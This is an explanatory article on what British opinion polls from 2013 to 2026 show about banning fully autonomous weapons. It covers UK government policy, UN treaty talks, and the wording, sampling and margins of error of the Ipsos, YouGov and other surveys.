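# British public opinion on banning fully autonomous weapons: what the polls show

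## What have people in Britain been asked about autonomous weapons?

A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, while campaigners and newspapers call them "killer robots". States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants a treaty to prohibit them. Over roughly the same period, polling companies have asked people in Britain for their views. The best-known polls are three by Ipsos, a market research firm, and campaigners have cited them in arguing for a ban. How well the polls support that argument depends on their questions, most of which did not mention a ban.

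### The weapon and the ban

The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, chooses what to hit and fires. Once a fully autonomous weapon is launched, its sensors and software find something that fits a stored description of a target, and the weapon strikes it without a person making that choice. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon in this sense if a human chooses each target. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of the weapons, argued in evidence to a committee of the UK Parliament that the autonomy that matters is in the "critical functions", meaning finding the target and deciding to kill.

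Article 36 (2023), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, quotes a similar definition from a paper that the United States submitted to the UN talks with British support. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, begins the glossary of its briefing *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) by warning that terminology in the field is inconsistent.

Strictly speaking, a ban would be a legally binding international agreement that prohibits fully autonomous weapons. The obvious place to negotiate one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states have held the talks. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the CCW, which states adopted in 1980, is a framework with five protocols, each with rules for one class of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A sixth protocol could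 cover autonomous weapons, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block it.

A treaty on autonomous weapons need not ban them all. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for prohibitions on those that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, and for binding regulation more generally. The milder draft text that states were considering in 2025 required "appropriate human judgement and control" but did not prohibit autonomous weapons aimed at people. So a person can favour a treaty without wanting all autonomous weapons outlawed, and a poll question about a "treaty" may not measure the same thing as one about a "ban".

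### What the British government says

For over a decade, British governments have held much the same position: Britain does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but it has not backed a new treaty against them. When the Ministry of Defence restated its policy in a 2017 doctrine paper, Sharkey told The Verge that this had been "pretty much the standard MoD line" since 2013, but was now worded more strongly and presented as the whole government's position. He thought it was far from an ironclad commitment. Ministers could, for example, have supported an international moratorium.

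The United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, submitted in 2024, is the fullest recent statement of the government's position. The government went beyond a promise about its own forces by writing that no state should develop or deploy fully autonomous weapons. It also rejected the case for new law. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, applies to every weapon whatever the technology, and the government saw "no gap" in how it covers autonomy. It wanted the CCW to produce an authoritative statement of how the existing law applies, along with norms and good practice.

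The government's definition of "fully autonomous" partly explains why it does not support prohibiting weapons that it believes no state should have. It means weapons that work without "context appropriate human involvement", or for which no human is responsible and accountable. On this view, human involvement can come in the specification, the testing, the approval for use or the commander's decision to deploy. A weapon that chose its own target after launch might therefore fall outside the definition, provided that enough people had set its limits beforehand and somebody was accountable for the result. The government also maintains in the same document that nobody can transfer accountability to any machine, however autonomous. If that is right, a weapon for which no human is accountable is close to a legal impossibility, and a promise not to build one would restrict the government very little.

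The pledge seems to cover fewer weapons than the ordinary definition, but it is hard to know how many fewer because "context appropriate" has no fixed threshold. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged Parliament to support a working definition for Britain in line with those of partners such as the United States. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, has listed Britain among the countries investing heavily in "various autonomous weapons systems", though such investment is compatible with the pledge under the government's definition.

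Labour's return to office in 2024 changed the government's tone more than its policy. That September the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the UN General Assembly that armed forces were deploying AI "without agreed rules". A month later, a defence minister was asked whether ministers supported a treaty on autonomous weapons. He or she did not say yes or no, but replied that Britain was working "constructively and proactively" within the CCW. The campaign group Article 36 reports the exchange in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a sharply critical account of what happened next. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft text ready for negotiation. France, Germany and 14 other NATO members signed. Britain did not, although it had helped to lead a statement in May calling the CCW the world's "best opportunity" for progress. Article 36 interprets the May statement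 as an attempt to keep the subject out of a rival forum in New York.

Support for a treaty has meanwhile grown a good deal. In January 2019 Amnesty International UK counted 28 countries in favour of a ban. By September 2026 Automated Decision Research, a group that monitors states' positions, had counted 130 in favour of a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The two figures are not quite comparable, because such an instrument could stop short of a ban. Of the states the group tracks, 76 were ready to negotiate on the existing draft.

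On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Britain was not one of them, so it voted in favour, abstained or was absent. Even a vote in favour would not have committed it to a treaty, because an "instrument" can be non-binding.

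The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Delegates had to decide whether to open negotiations and whether the outcome should be legally binding, as Edwards (2026) explained on the opening day in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and in the early hours of Saturday 21 November the conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The talks will run until 2028 with 128 countries taking part, according to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is not yet clear whether any outcome will be binding. Russia could hold out against the majority because the CCW works by consensus, a rule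 Britain called "crucial" in 2024, arguing that rules must include the countries likely to build the weapons.

### The surveys

The table lists the three Ipsos surveys and two from 2026. The 2018 and 2020 rows draw on Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of* (2019) and *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The January 2026 survey comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), an academic study of attitudes to military AI. Løvold's October report mentions the most recent poll, by the survey company Dynata and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks.

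| Date | Pollster | Who commissioned it | Sample | What it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Ipsos | Not named in Ipsos's later releases | British figure not given in Ipsos's later releases | Use in war |
| 26 November to 7 December 2018 | Ipsos | Human Rights Watch, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | 1,001 in Great Britain | Use in war |
| 20 November to 4 December 2020 | Ipsos | Human Rights Watch, for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | About 1,000 in Great Britain | Use in war |
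| January 2026 | Ipsos | Jungherr and colleagues | 9,000 in nine countries, the UK among them | Support for six military uses of AI |
| Published October 2026 | Dynata | Future of Life Institute | Not given by Løvold | A treaty to control the use of AI weapons |

Ipsos used the same wording in 2017, 2018 and 2020. It told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and explained that these would select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike present-day drones, where humans do both. It then asked how people felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". Respondents could support or oppose it, strongly or somewhat, or say they were not sure. Ipsos did not use the phrase "killer robots". Mentioning a UN review might have primed some people to see the weapons as a problem,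 but the explanation is otherwise plain, and it matches the usual definition better than the British government's definition does.

Jungherr and colleagues described six military uses of AI, varying whether the use was lethal and how much control humans had handed over. The AI either only advised, acted with a human in the loop, or acted alone. One of the six uses was fully autonomous lethal force. This design can separate dislike of autonomous killing from dislike of military AI in general, which a single question cannot do.

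### Four things a question can measure

None of this yet shows what people think of a ban. Polls on the subject can measure at least four attitudes, and one person may hold almost any combination of them.

Ipsos measured approval of use in war, meaning whether it would be acceptable for armed forces to send these weapons into battle. Questions about concern or comfort are vaguer. Someone may feel deeply uneasy about a weapon and still think the army needs it, so a high level of worry does not mean opposition. Questions about approval of development concern research and spending. A respondent who would never want Britain to use such weapons first might still want it to build them, to deter an enemy or learn how to defend against one.

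Support for a treaty is a question about international law, so it raises issues that the other questions leave out, such as whether Russia or China would obey and whether inspectors could tell an autonomous drone from a piloted one when the difference may be a matter of software. A person who opposes the weapons may answer no to both and see little use in a treaty. Someone else may accept British use of the weapons while rivals have them, but prefer an agreement under which nobody does. The British government says that no state should deploy fully autonomous weapons, as it defines them, which Ipsos would count as opposition to the weapons, but it does not support a treaty to forbid them.

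In October 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their own country "should work towards an international ban" on autonomous weapons (wording from Stop Killer Robots). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the poll, which did not include Britain (Human Rights Watch 2019 lists the countries). British respondents were asked about a treaty in the 2026 Dynata poll. As Løvold describes it, though, the treaty was one to "control" the use of "AI weapons", which is weaker than a ban and covers more than fully autonomous weapons.

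### How the samples work

Ipsos drew its 2018 and 2020 respondents from an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. For a probability sample, researchers select people at random, for instance from a list of postal addresses, so everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Statisticians use that known chance to calculate a margin of error. Because panel members volunteer, their chance of selection is unknown, and Ipsos therefore states that margins of error do not apply to polls of this kind.

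Pollsters weight a panel sample to make it resemble the country. If young men make up 10 per cent of adults but only 5 per cent of the sample, each young man's answers count double. Ipsos weighted its national samples to census data. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the pollster has measured. If people who join panels are keener on technology than their neighbours of the same age and sex, the weighted results will still be skewed towards people who are keen on technology.

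Weighting also makes the result less precise, because some people's answers count more than others'. The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, *n*Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)², where *n* is the number of respondents and *w* is each respondent's weight. It equals 1 if everyone counts the same. Ipsos reported a design effect of 1.5 for the 2018 survey, so its 1,001 interviews were about as precise as 667 unweighted ones.

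Ipsos reports a credibility interval for its online polls instead of a margin of error. For a sample of 1,000, the interval is plus or minus 3.5 points. It is similar to a margin of error but relies on a statistical model rather than random selection, so its accuracy depends on how closely the weighted panel resembles the population. For 2018 Ipsos also gave a figure adjusted for the design effect, plus or minus 5 points. With that adjustment, a result of 52 per cent would be compatible with anything from 47 to 57 per cent, so it could not establish a majority. Comparing two surveys combines the uncertainty of both, so a change between two samples of 1,000 has to reach about 5 points, or about 7 on the adjusted figure, to be distinguishable from chance variation. The intervals do not account for respondents misunderstanding a question or for people the panel never reaches.

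The surveys also covered slightly different age groups. In Britain, Ipsos interviewed people aged 16 to 64 in 2018 and 16 to 74 in 2020, so neither survey included anyone aged 75 or over.

Neither poll covers Northern Ireland. Ipsos sampled Great Britain (England, Scotland and Wales), but campaigners usually report the result as the view of "the UK". The error is small because Northern Ireland has under 3 per cent of the UK's population. Even if opinion there differed from the rest by 20 points, including it would move the national figure by little more than half a point.

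## What did the Ipsos surveys of 2017, 2018 and 2020 find in Britain?

In each of the three surveys, a little over half of British respondents opposed using lethal autonomous weapons systems in war. About a fifth supported it in 2017 and 2018, and about a quarter were not sure.

| Survey | British sample | Oppose | Support | Not sure | Oppose, among those with a view | Average opposition, all countries |
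|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 1,005 | 55% | 21% | 24% | 72% | 56% |
| Late 2018 | 1,001 | 54% | 21% | 25% | 72% | 61% |
| Late 2020 | About 1,000 | 56% | Not in the releases | Not in the releases | Not known | 61% |

The 2017 results come from the data file issued with Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. That year 36 per cent of British respondents were strongly opposed, making up nearly two-thirds of all opponents. Ipsos merged strong and mild opposition in its 2018 country table, so we can't tell whether strong opposition grew in Britain. The table also leaves out the unsure. The 25 per cent above is 100 minus the percentages for the other two answers, and rounding could make it a point too high or too low.

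The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* gives the British figure for opposition in 2020 but not the figure for support. Ipsos reported that the countries with the highest shares of unsure respondents that year were France (30 per cent), Japan (29) and the Netherlands (26). Britain's unsure share was therefore no more than about 26 per cent, so at least 18 per cent were in support. If support stayed at 21 per cent, then 23 per cent were unsure and 73 per cent of those with a view were opposed.

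Leaving out people who were unsure raises opposition from 55 to 72 per cent in 2017 (55 ÷ (55 + 21)) and from 54 to 72 per cent in 2018 (54 ÷ (54 + 21)). The higher figures describe only people who had made up their minds. They would apply to the whole public only if the undecided quarter eventually split the same way, and the surveys don't show how it would split.

### Why Britain ranks low

In 2018, British opposition to fully autonomous weapons was the sixth-lowest of 26 countries, above only India, Israel, Brazil, Japan and the United States. In 2020 it was again the sixth-lowest, this time of 28 countries, above India, France, China, Israel and the United States. The exact rank does not mean much, since five countries were within five points above Britain in 2018, but both surveys put Britain in the lower part of the list.

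In 2018, 21 per cent of British respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, close to the survey average of 22 per cent. But 25 per cent were unsure, compared with 17 per cent on average. Only Japan (38 per cent) and Australia (26 per cent) had a larger share of unsure respondents, while Canada and France had the same share as Britain.

Among people with a view, Britain looks fairly typical. Its figure was 72 per cent in 2017, slightly above the all-country figure of 70, and in 2018 it was slightly below the all-country figure of 73. Leaving out people without a view moves Britain up to tenth-lowest of the 26 countries in 2018.

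### The 2017 survey

Respondents read the same text in 2018 and 2020 but a slightly different one in 2017, although Ipsos stated in 2021 that the text was the same in all three surveys. The 2017 wording is preserved in *New poll indicates that 55% of Canadians oppose autonomous weapons systems*, a notice that Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the Campaign, published when the results came out.

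All three versions opened with the UN review and contrasted the weapons with present-day drones. In 2017, Ipsos called them "autonomous weapons systems" and asked about "the use of autonomous weapons in war". From 2018 it called them "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in both places. It also changed the statement that the systems "are capable of" selecting and attacking targets by themselves to say that they "would be capable of" doing so. The country analysis in Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) says that the new version "slightly revises the question".

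The word "lethal" may have increased opposition by reminding people that the weapons kill. The change of tense could have affected opposition in either direction, because a hypothetical weapon may seem less alarming than an existing one, or less useful. A pollster could measure the effect by giving each version to a random half of the same sample, but Ipsos described no such test in its releases. British answers hardly changed between 2017 and 2018, so either the new wording made little difference in Britain or it offset a small fall in opposition.

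The change in wording matters more for the international average, which rose by five points when it was made and then stayed at 61 per cent when Ipsos repeated the question unchanged. The word "lethal" could have caused some of the rise.

It is less clear whether anyone commissioned the 2017 survey. Ipsos named no client in its release and described the survey as one it ran every month in 25 countries. Mines Action Canada also treated the results as Ipsos' own and did not claim that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had any part in them. However, *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), a report on a workshop about measuring AI, credits the Campaign with commissioning the 2017 poll as well as the later one. This is probably a mistake, because the Campaign's own *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* names the Campaign as the client for 2018 but describes the 2017 survey only as "conducted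 by the same company".

### Did British opposition change?

British opposition went from 55 to 54 to 56 per cent. Changes this small are well within what chance would produce. The uncertainty of a difference between two independent samples is the square root of the sum of the squares of their intervals:

- with Ipsos' standard 3.5-point interval, √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.9 points
- with the 5-point interval adjusted for weighting, √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points

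The fall of one point, the rise of two and the overall rise of one are all much smaller than either figure. Ipsos published the adjusted interval only for 2018, so using it for the other years assumes that their weighting was similar. The adjustment is also somewhat cautious. Multiplying 3.5 by the square root of the design effect of 1.5 gives 4.3 points rather than 5, but a change would still have to reach about 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

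With the adjusted interval of 5 points either way, no single survey establishes a majority (the range for 2018 is 49 to 59 per cent). If opinion did not change between surveys, the three can be treated as one sample of about 3,000 with an average of 55 per cent. The interval then narrows to 5 ÷ √3, or 2.9 points either way, which gives a range of 52 to 58 per cent, a modest majority. Pooling reduces only chance error, so it does not correct any skew in who joins online panels, which all three surveys probably share.

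Even the two-point rise between 2018 and 2020 may be due to a change in the ages sampled rather than a change in opinion. The British sample stopped at age 64 in 2018 and at 74 in 2020, and older people are more likely to oppose the weapons. Across all the countries surveyed in 2020, Ipsos found that 54 per cent of under-35s and 69 per cent of people aged 50 to 74 were opposed. Its releases for the 2018 and 2020 surveys don't break down the British answers by age, so what follows is only an illustration.

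Suppose that opposition among British people aged 16 to 64 stayed at exactly 54 per cent. Suppose also that people aged 65 to 74 made up 14 per cent of the 2020 sample, roughly their share of the population, and that 69 per cent of them were opposed. The overall result would then be

0.86 × 54 + 0.14 × 69 = 56.1 per cent.

Adding the older group would have raised the figure by two points without anybody changing their mind. If only 62 per cent of the older group had been opposed, the increase would have been about one point.

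### Britain and the international average

In January 2017 Britain was one point below the average for all countries. By late 2018 it was seven points below, because the average had risen to 61 per cent but the British figure had not. The average barely changed between then and 2020. Ipsos gives 61 per cent for 2020, while Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) and the Campaign both give 62. The Campaign's published figures for the 28 countries average 61.4, which is closer to the Ipsos figure.

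The 56 per cent figure for 2017 covers 23 countries. Ipsos added Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands in 2018, and the 2020 results also include Norway and Switzerland. These additions did not cause the rise, since the original 23 countries alone averaged 61.0 per cent in 2018 and 61.5 per cent in 2020.

A few countries account for much of the five-point rise in average opposition between 2017 and 2018. According to Human Rights Watch, opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, which together contributed about two of the five points. It fell in nine of the 23 countries, including Britain. Some of the movements are hard to believe as changes of opinion. In France, opposition rose by 13 points to 59 per cent in 2018 and then dropped to 47 in 2020. In Brazil, it fell by 6 points and then rose by 16. The French and Brazilian samples in 2018 were as large as the British one, so sampling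 chance can't easily explain such swings, but differences in who joined the panel from one survey to the next might. The British results look unusually steady compared with those from these countries.

British opinion may still have moved with the average. Between 2017 and 2018 the British figure fell by 1 point, with an adjusted margin of error of 7 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of 8 to a rise of 6. That range includes the five-point rise in the average, though the unadjusted interval just excludes it. From 2017 to 2020 the British figure rose by 1 point, and even the unadjusted interval includes a rise of 5.

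Canada's results show how weak the evidence for a difference between countries can be. In 2017 they were almost the same as Britain's, with 55 per cent opposed (34 per cent strongly) and 25 per cent uncertain. Canadian opposition was 60 per cent in both 2018 and 2020, so it rose with the average while Britain's did not, but Human Rights Watch counted the Canadian increase to 2018 as within the margin of error.

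### Why British opponents objected

In 2018 Ipsos showed opponents a list of concerns and let them choose as many as they shared. In Britain 549 people answered.

| Concern | British opponents | Average, all countries |
|---|---|---|
| The weapons would cross a moral line, because machines should not be allowed to kill | 77% | 66% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 60% | 45% |
| They would be unaccountable | 48% | 54% |
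| They would be illegal | 19% | 21% |
| They would be too expensive | 7% | 10% |
| Something else | 7% | 9% |
| Don't know | 5% | 4% |

Ipsos printed the country results in two blocks and repeated the average in each. For "unaccountable", the average is 54 per cent in the first block and 48 in the second. The first is correct, because it matches the text of the release and the 26 country figures average about 55. The 48 may be a copying slip, since it is also the British figure in the same row. British opponents were therefore six points less likely than average to choose "unaccountable", although the second block makes them look typical.

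For a sample of 500, the interval is plus or minus 5 points, or 6.5 when adjusted for weighting. The moral objection and the worry about technical failure were therefore clearly more common in Britain than on average. The moral objection was more common only in France (85 per cent) and Hungary (81). The difference on accountability is borderline, and the differences on illegality and cost are too small to be meaningful.

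Of the two most common concerns, the fear that the weapons will malfunction may produce less lasting opposition, because better engineering could in principle reassure people who hold it but not those who think that machines should never be allowed to kill. At least 37 per cent of British opponents must have chosen both concerns, since the shares choosing each, 77 and 60 per cent, add up to 137.

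Of all British respondents, about 42 per cent opposed the weapons and chose the moral objection (77 per cent of the 54 per cent who were opposed). About 12 per cent opposed them without choosing it. If everyone in this second group dropped their opposition because the weapons were perfectly reliable, opposition would fall to about 42 per cent, still twice the level of support in 2018.

These reasons should be treated with some caution, because people readily tick items on a list that they would not have thought of themselves. The moral option also included an argument, "because machines should not be allowed to kill", while the other options only stated a concern. Ipsos did not ask opponents which concern mattered most to them. It asked only opponents for their reasons, so the surveys do not show why a fifth of British respondents supported the weapons or why a quarter were undecided.

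## Do other polls show support for a ban?

YouGov asked British people about a treaty before Ipsos first asked about using the weapons in war. In its November 2013 poll, a few months after the Labour MP Nia Griffith had called for a worldwide ban, 44 per cent supported Britain signing an international agreement to ban fully autonomous weapons, 27 per cent opposed it, and 30 per cent did not know (Jordan, 2013, *'Killer robots' expected by 2033*).

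Support led opposition by 17 points but fell short of a majority. Among people with a view, 62 per cent were in favour (44 ÷ (44 + 27)). Jordan's article gives no sample size, but chance is very unlikely to explain the lead, since even with only 500 respondents its margin of error would be about 7 points. The large undecided group matters more than sampling error, because if a little over a fifth of them had come down in favour, a majority would have supported the ban.

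Liberal Democrat voters favoured a ban by 61 per cent to 21, and Londoners by 53 to 19. Supporters of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to take Britain out of the European Union, split almost evenly, 36 to 35. Many of them distrusted international commitments of any kind, so their answers may reflect their views on treaties as much as their views on weapons.

In January 2017, when Ipsos first asked about use in war, 55 per cent of British respondents were opposed, compared with the 44 per cent who supported a ban in YouGov's poll. The polls were conducted three years apart by different companies, and opinion may have changed in between. If both figures had described the public at the same time, at least 11 per cent of people would have opposed the weapons without supporting a ban. The comparison is a reason not to treat opposition to use as support for a treaty.

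YouGov's result is also 13 years old. The 2026 Dynata poll does not update it, because the treaty in that poll would control AI weapons rather than ban fully autonomous ones.

### The European poll of 2019

YouGov found much stronger support in October 2019, when it asked people in ten other European countries whether their own country should work towards a ban. Human Rights Watch reported that 73 per cent said yes and 13 per cent no, while 14 per cent were unsure or preferred not to answer. Support ranged from 60 per cent in Finland, where 28 per cent did not know, to 81 per cent in Ireland.

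Stop Killer Robots' *New European poll shows public favour banning killer robots* notes that six of the ten countries had also taken part in the 2018 Ipsos survey. In those six, support for working towards a ban was 80 per cent in the Netherlands, 78 in Hungary, 77 in Spain, 75 in Italy, 71 in Belgium and 69 in Germany, an average of 75. Average opposition to use in the 2018 survey was 61 per cent, but that survey included countries such as India, where opposition was much lower. Some of the 14-point difference therefore comes from the choice of countries, not the question.

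Adding those 14 points to the 54 per cent of British respondents who opposed use in 2018 would be a mistake. It would put support for a ban at 68 per cent, which is 24 points more than YouGov found when it asked British people directly. British support for a ban may have risen a good deal after 2013, but the European poll can't show by how much.

The wording probably contributed to the high European figures. To "work towards" a ban is a smaller commitment than to sign one, and a person could agree while wanting to see the text first. The question also asked whether people agreed with a proposal, and some respondents tend to say yes to such questions whatever the subject. Ipsos instead offered support and opposition as equal choices.

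National circumstances may matter too. Ireland is militarily neutral and would give up little by renouncing these weapons, while Finland has a long border with Russia. But such circumstances don't fully explain the results, because Switzerland, which is neutral, and Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, both came out at 72 per cent. Britain has larger armed forces than most of the ten and invests heavily in military autonomy, so its public might weigh the drawbacks of a ban differently.

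### What worries people

Later British polls mostly asked how people felt about autonomous weapons. In November and December 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain about 17 uses of AI for their report *How do people feel about AI?* The adults came from a panel that the research company Kantar had recruited at random. Autonomous weapons concerned 71 per cent of those asked, just behind driverless cars at 72 per cent. Each person was asked about only one of these two uses, so the 71 per cent comes from part of the sample, probably about half.

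The institutes described the weapons as systems that, once launched, can "identify, select or attack targets without further human intervention". The "or" makes this broader than the usual definition because, read literally, it includes a missile that only identifies targets and leaves the choice to a person. Most respondents probably did not read it that closely.

Respondents then chose from a list of possible benefits and a list of possible concerns, ticking as many as they liked. Several items on the two lists were mirror images of each other:

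| Subject | Chose the benefit | Chose the opposite concern |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' lives | 54% (some lives preserved) | 21% (more soldiers harmed or killed) |
| Civilians | 36% (fewer harmed or killed) | 33% (more harmed or killed) |
| Identifying targets | 34% (more accurate than soldiers) | 29% (less accurate than soldiers) |
| Targeting people for their characteristics | 26% (less likely than soldiers) | 22% (more likely than soldiers) |

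In every row more people chose the benefit, though only the difference on soldiers' lives is large. So many of the 71 per cent who were concerned did not expect the weapons to do worse than soldiers. The most common worries were about control, with 54 per cent thinking defence staff would rely too heavily on the technology and 53 per cent thinking it would be hard to know who was responsible for a mistake. Fewer worried that the weapons would be unreliable (41 per cent) or that military decisions would become harder to understand (39 per cent).

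A ban would address these worries, but weaker rules might too. Rules that always made a named commander responsible could satisfy someone mainly concerned about accountability, and the British government already accepts that somebody must be accountable. The institutes also found that 62 per cent would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations guided its use, but that question was about AI in general.

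The institutes' lists left out a major concern, that the weapons would cross a moral line. In 2018, 77 per cent of British opponents told Ipsos that they would. When the institutes asked about concerns, only 2 per cent chose "something else". Their results therefore can't show how many people object to any killing by machines, and these are the people a ban would suit best.

### Comfort and discomfort in 2025

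Ipsos polled on the subject again in autumn 2024 for Lex International, a fund that supports work on international law. It interviewed about 1,000 people in Great Britain as part of a 27-country survey on developing as well as using autonomous weapons. Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) describes the method but gives no results for any country.

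The British results from the following summer are much fuller. Between 30 May and 4 June 2025, Ipsos asked 3,727 people aged 16 and over how comfortable they were with AI in weapons that "select and engage targets without human involvement". Ipsos drew the sample from its randomly recruited KnowledgePanel. Unlike the earlier Ipsos surveys, this one included Northern Ireland and people over 75.

Ipsos has published two figures for the share who were uncomfortable. A chart in *AI Tracker* (2025) gives 68 per cent, while the press summary, *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, gives 66. The full tables in Ipsos' *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* (2025) show that 66 is right. After weighting, 2,478 of the 3,727 were uncomfortable, or 66.5 per cent. The 68 matches the unweighted count of 2,519 and looks like a mistake, since the other figures in the same bar of the chart are weighted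 and the bar adds up to 101. The press summary also describes 66 per cent as "over two thirds", when it is just under.

Only 15 per cent were comfortable, and 14 per cent were neither comfortable nor uncomfortable. While 39 per cent were very uncomfortable, only 4 per cent were very comfortable. A majority of each main party's voters were uncomfortable.

| Vote at the 2024 general election | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
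|---|---|---|
| Green | 85% | 7% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72% | 14% |
| Labour | 70% | 14% |
| Conservative | 65% | 16% |
| Reform UK | 60% | 19% |
| All respondents | 66% | 15% |

Reform UK now holds a similar political position to UKIP's in 2013. UKIP supporters were evenly divided over a ban in 2013, but Reform voters in 2025 were uncomfortable with the weapons by about three to one. This is weak evidence, because the two electorates differ and the polls are 12 years apart, but it is consistent with dislike of the weapons being more widespread across the political spectrum than enthusiasm for a treaty. Londoners were unusually supportive of a ban in 2013, but in 2025 the share who were uncomfortable with the weapons, 62 per cent, was slightly below the national figure.

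Women (69 per cent) were a little more likely than men (64 per cent) to be uncomfortable. Age made less difference than the international Ipsos results would suggest. Discomfort was 57 per cent among people aged 25 to 34 and between 65 and 71 per cent in every other age group. Among those aged 65 to 74 it was 67 per cent, almost the same as among all younger respondents combined. If opposition to use follows the same pattern, adding 65- to 74-year-olds to the British sample in 2020 would barely have changed the result, which makes the wider age range a less likely explanation for that year's two-point rise.

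The 2022 survey points further in that direction. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute subtracted each person's level of concern from the level of benefit they saw, then compared groups while holding other characteristics constant. People aged 65 and over viewed autonomous weapons more favourably than younger people did. Graduates also viewed them more favourably than non-graduates, which seems to conflict with the 2025 tables, where 73 per cent of graduates were uncomfortable against 64 per cent of non-graduates. The 2025 figures are not adjusted for age or anything else, and they measure comfort rather than the balance of benefit and concern. These differences may explain the conflict, but it remains unclear how education is related to opinion in Britain.

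### Autonomous killing and other military AI

Some of this discomfort might be unease about any military use of AI. A rough check is possible with the 2025 survey, in which Ipsos asked the same people about two other military uses. According to the chart in the Ipsos tracker, 43 per cent were uncomfortable with AI giving commanders information to help them make decisions, and 31 per cent were comfortable. More people were comfortable (39 per cent) than uncomfortable (34 per cent) with the use of AI for intelligence gathering, such as surveillance and the analysis of large datasets.

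At least 23 per cent of respondents (66 minus 43) were therefore uncomfortable with autonomous weapons but not with AI advising commanders. The share is probably higher, since some people may have objected only to the advisory use. Ipsos introduced all three as uses of AI "in weapons systems", an odd description of intelligence gathering that may have made people warier of it.

Jungherr and colleagues separated the elements more carefully with their six military uses of AI. They asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate each use was, on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses did not involve lethal force:

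- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications

The other three did, with AI taking over more of the decision each time:

- identifying potential targets for future air strikes
- suggesting options for attack during a battle
- running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention"

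In every country people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the autonomous defence system came last. Removing human control also lowered ratings more for lethal uses. This is good evidence that people object to the combination of killing and autonomy rather than simply reacting to the word "AI".

The UK's average for the autonomous system was 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, the lowest of the nine countries. It was also the only average on the disapproving side of the midpoint, though only just. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on this scale it is 4.

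Its position at the bottom calls for some caution, because averages can be compared between countries only if people in each country use the scale in the same way, so that a 4 from a British respondent means the same as a 4 from a Chinese one. Jungherr and colleagues tested this and found that it held only when they grouped the answers into a lethal and a non-lethal set, not when they combined all six into a single scale. This supports comparing countries on lethal uses as a group, but gives less support to ranking them on one item.

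An average rating of 3.89 can be consistent with 66 per cent discomfort, because an average doesn't show how answers are spread. If 45 per cent of people gave ratings averaging 2, 15 per cent chose 4 and 40 per cent gave ratings averaging 6, the overall average would be 3.9, with more people against than for. People can also be uncomfortable with something without disapproving of it. And the item described a defensive system attacking enemy units on a battlefield, where civilians are easier to forget, while Ipsos' 2025 question named no target or purpose.

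### How context changes answers

The scenario a question describes can shift opinion a good deal. The political scientist Michael Horowitz tested this for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) by giving different versions of a scenario to randomly chosen groups of Americans. People were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and more willing to use them when that would protect American troops.

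Some opponents are more open to such influence than others. Jungherr and colleagues draw on later work by Horowitz and Maxey (2026), who distinguish opponents morally convinced that humans must make life-and-death decisions from those whose opposition depends on how well the weapons work and what they would achieve.

In their own survey, Jungherr and colleagues measured moral conviction by asking whether people agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, and with two similar statements. Across the nine countries, those who agreed more strongly rated the autonomous defence system lower. Belief in the benefits of AI for society predicted higher ratings, and did so about four times as strongly. A single survey can't show whether this link is causal, but if it is, coming to like AI more in daily life could be enough to soften British opinion on autonomous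 weapons.

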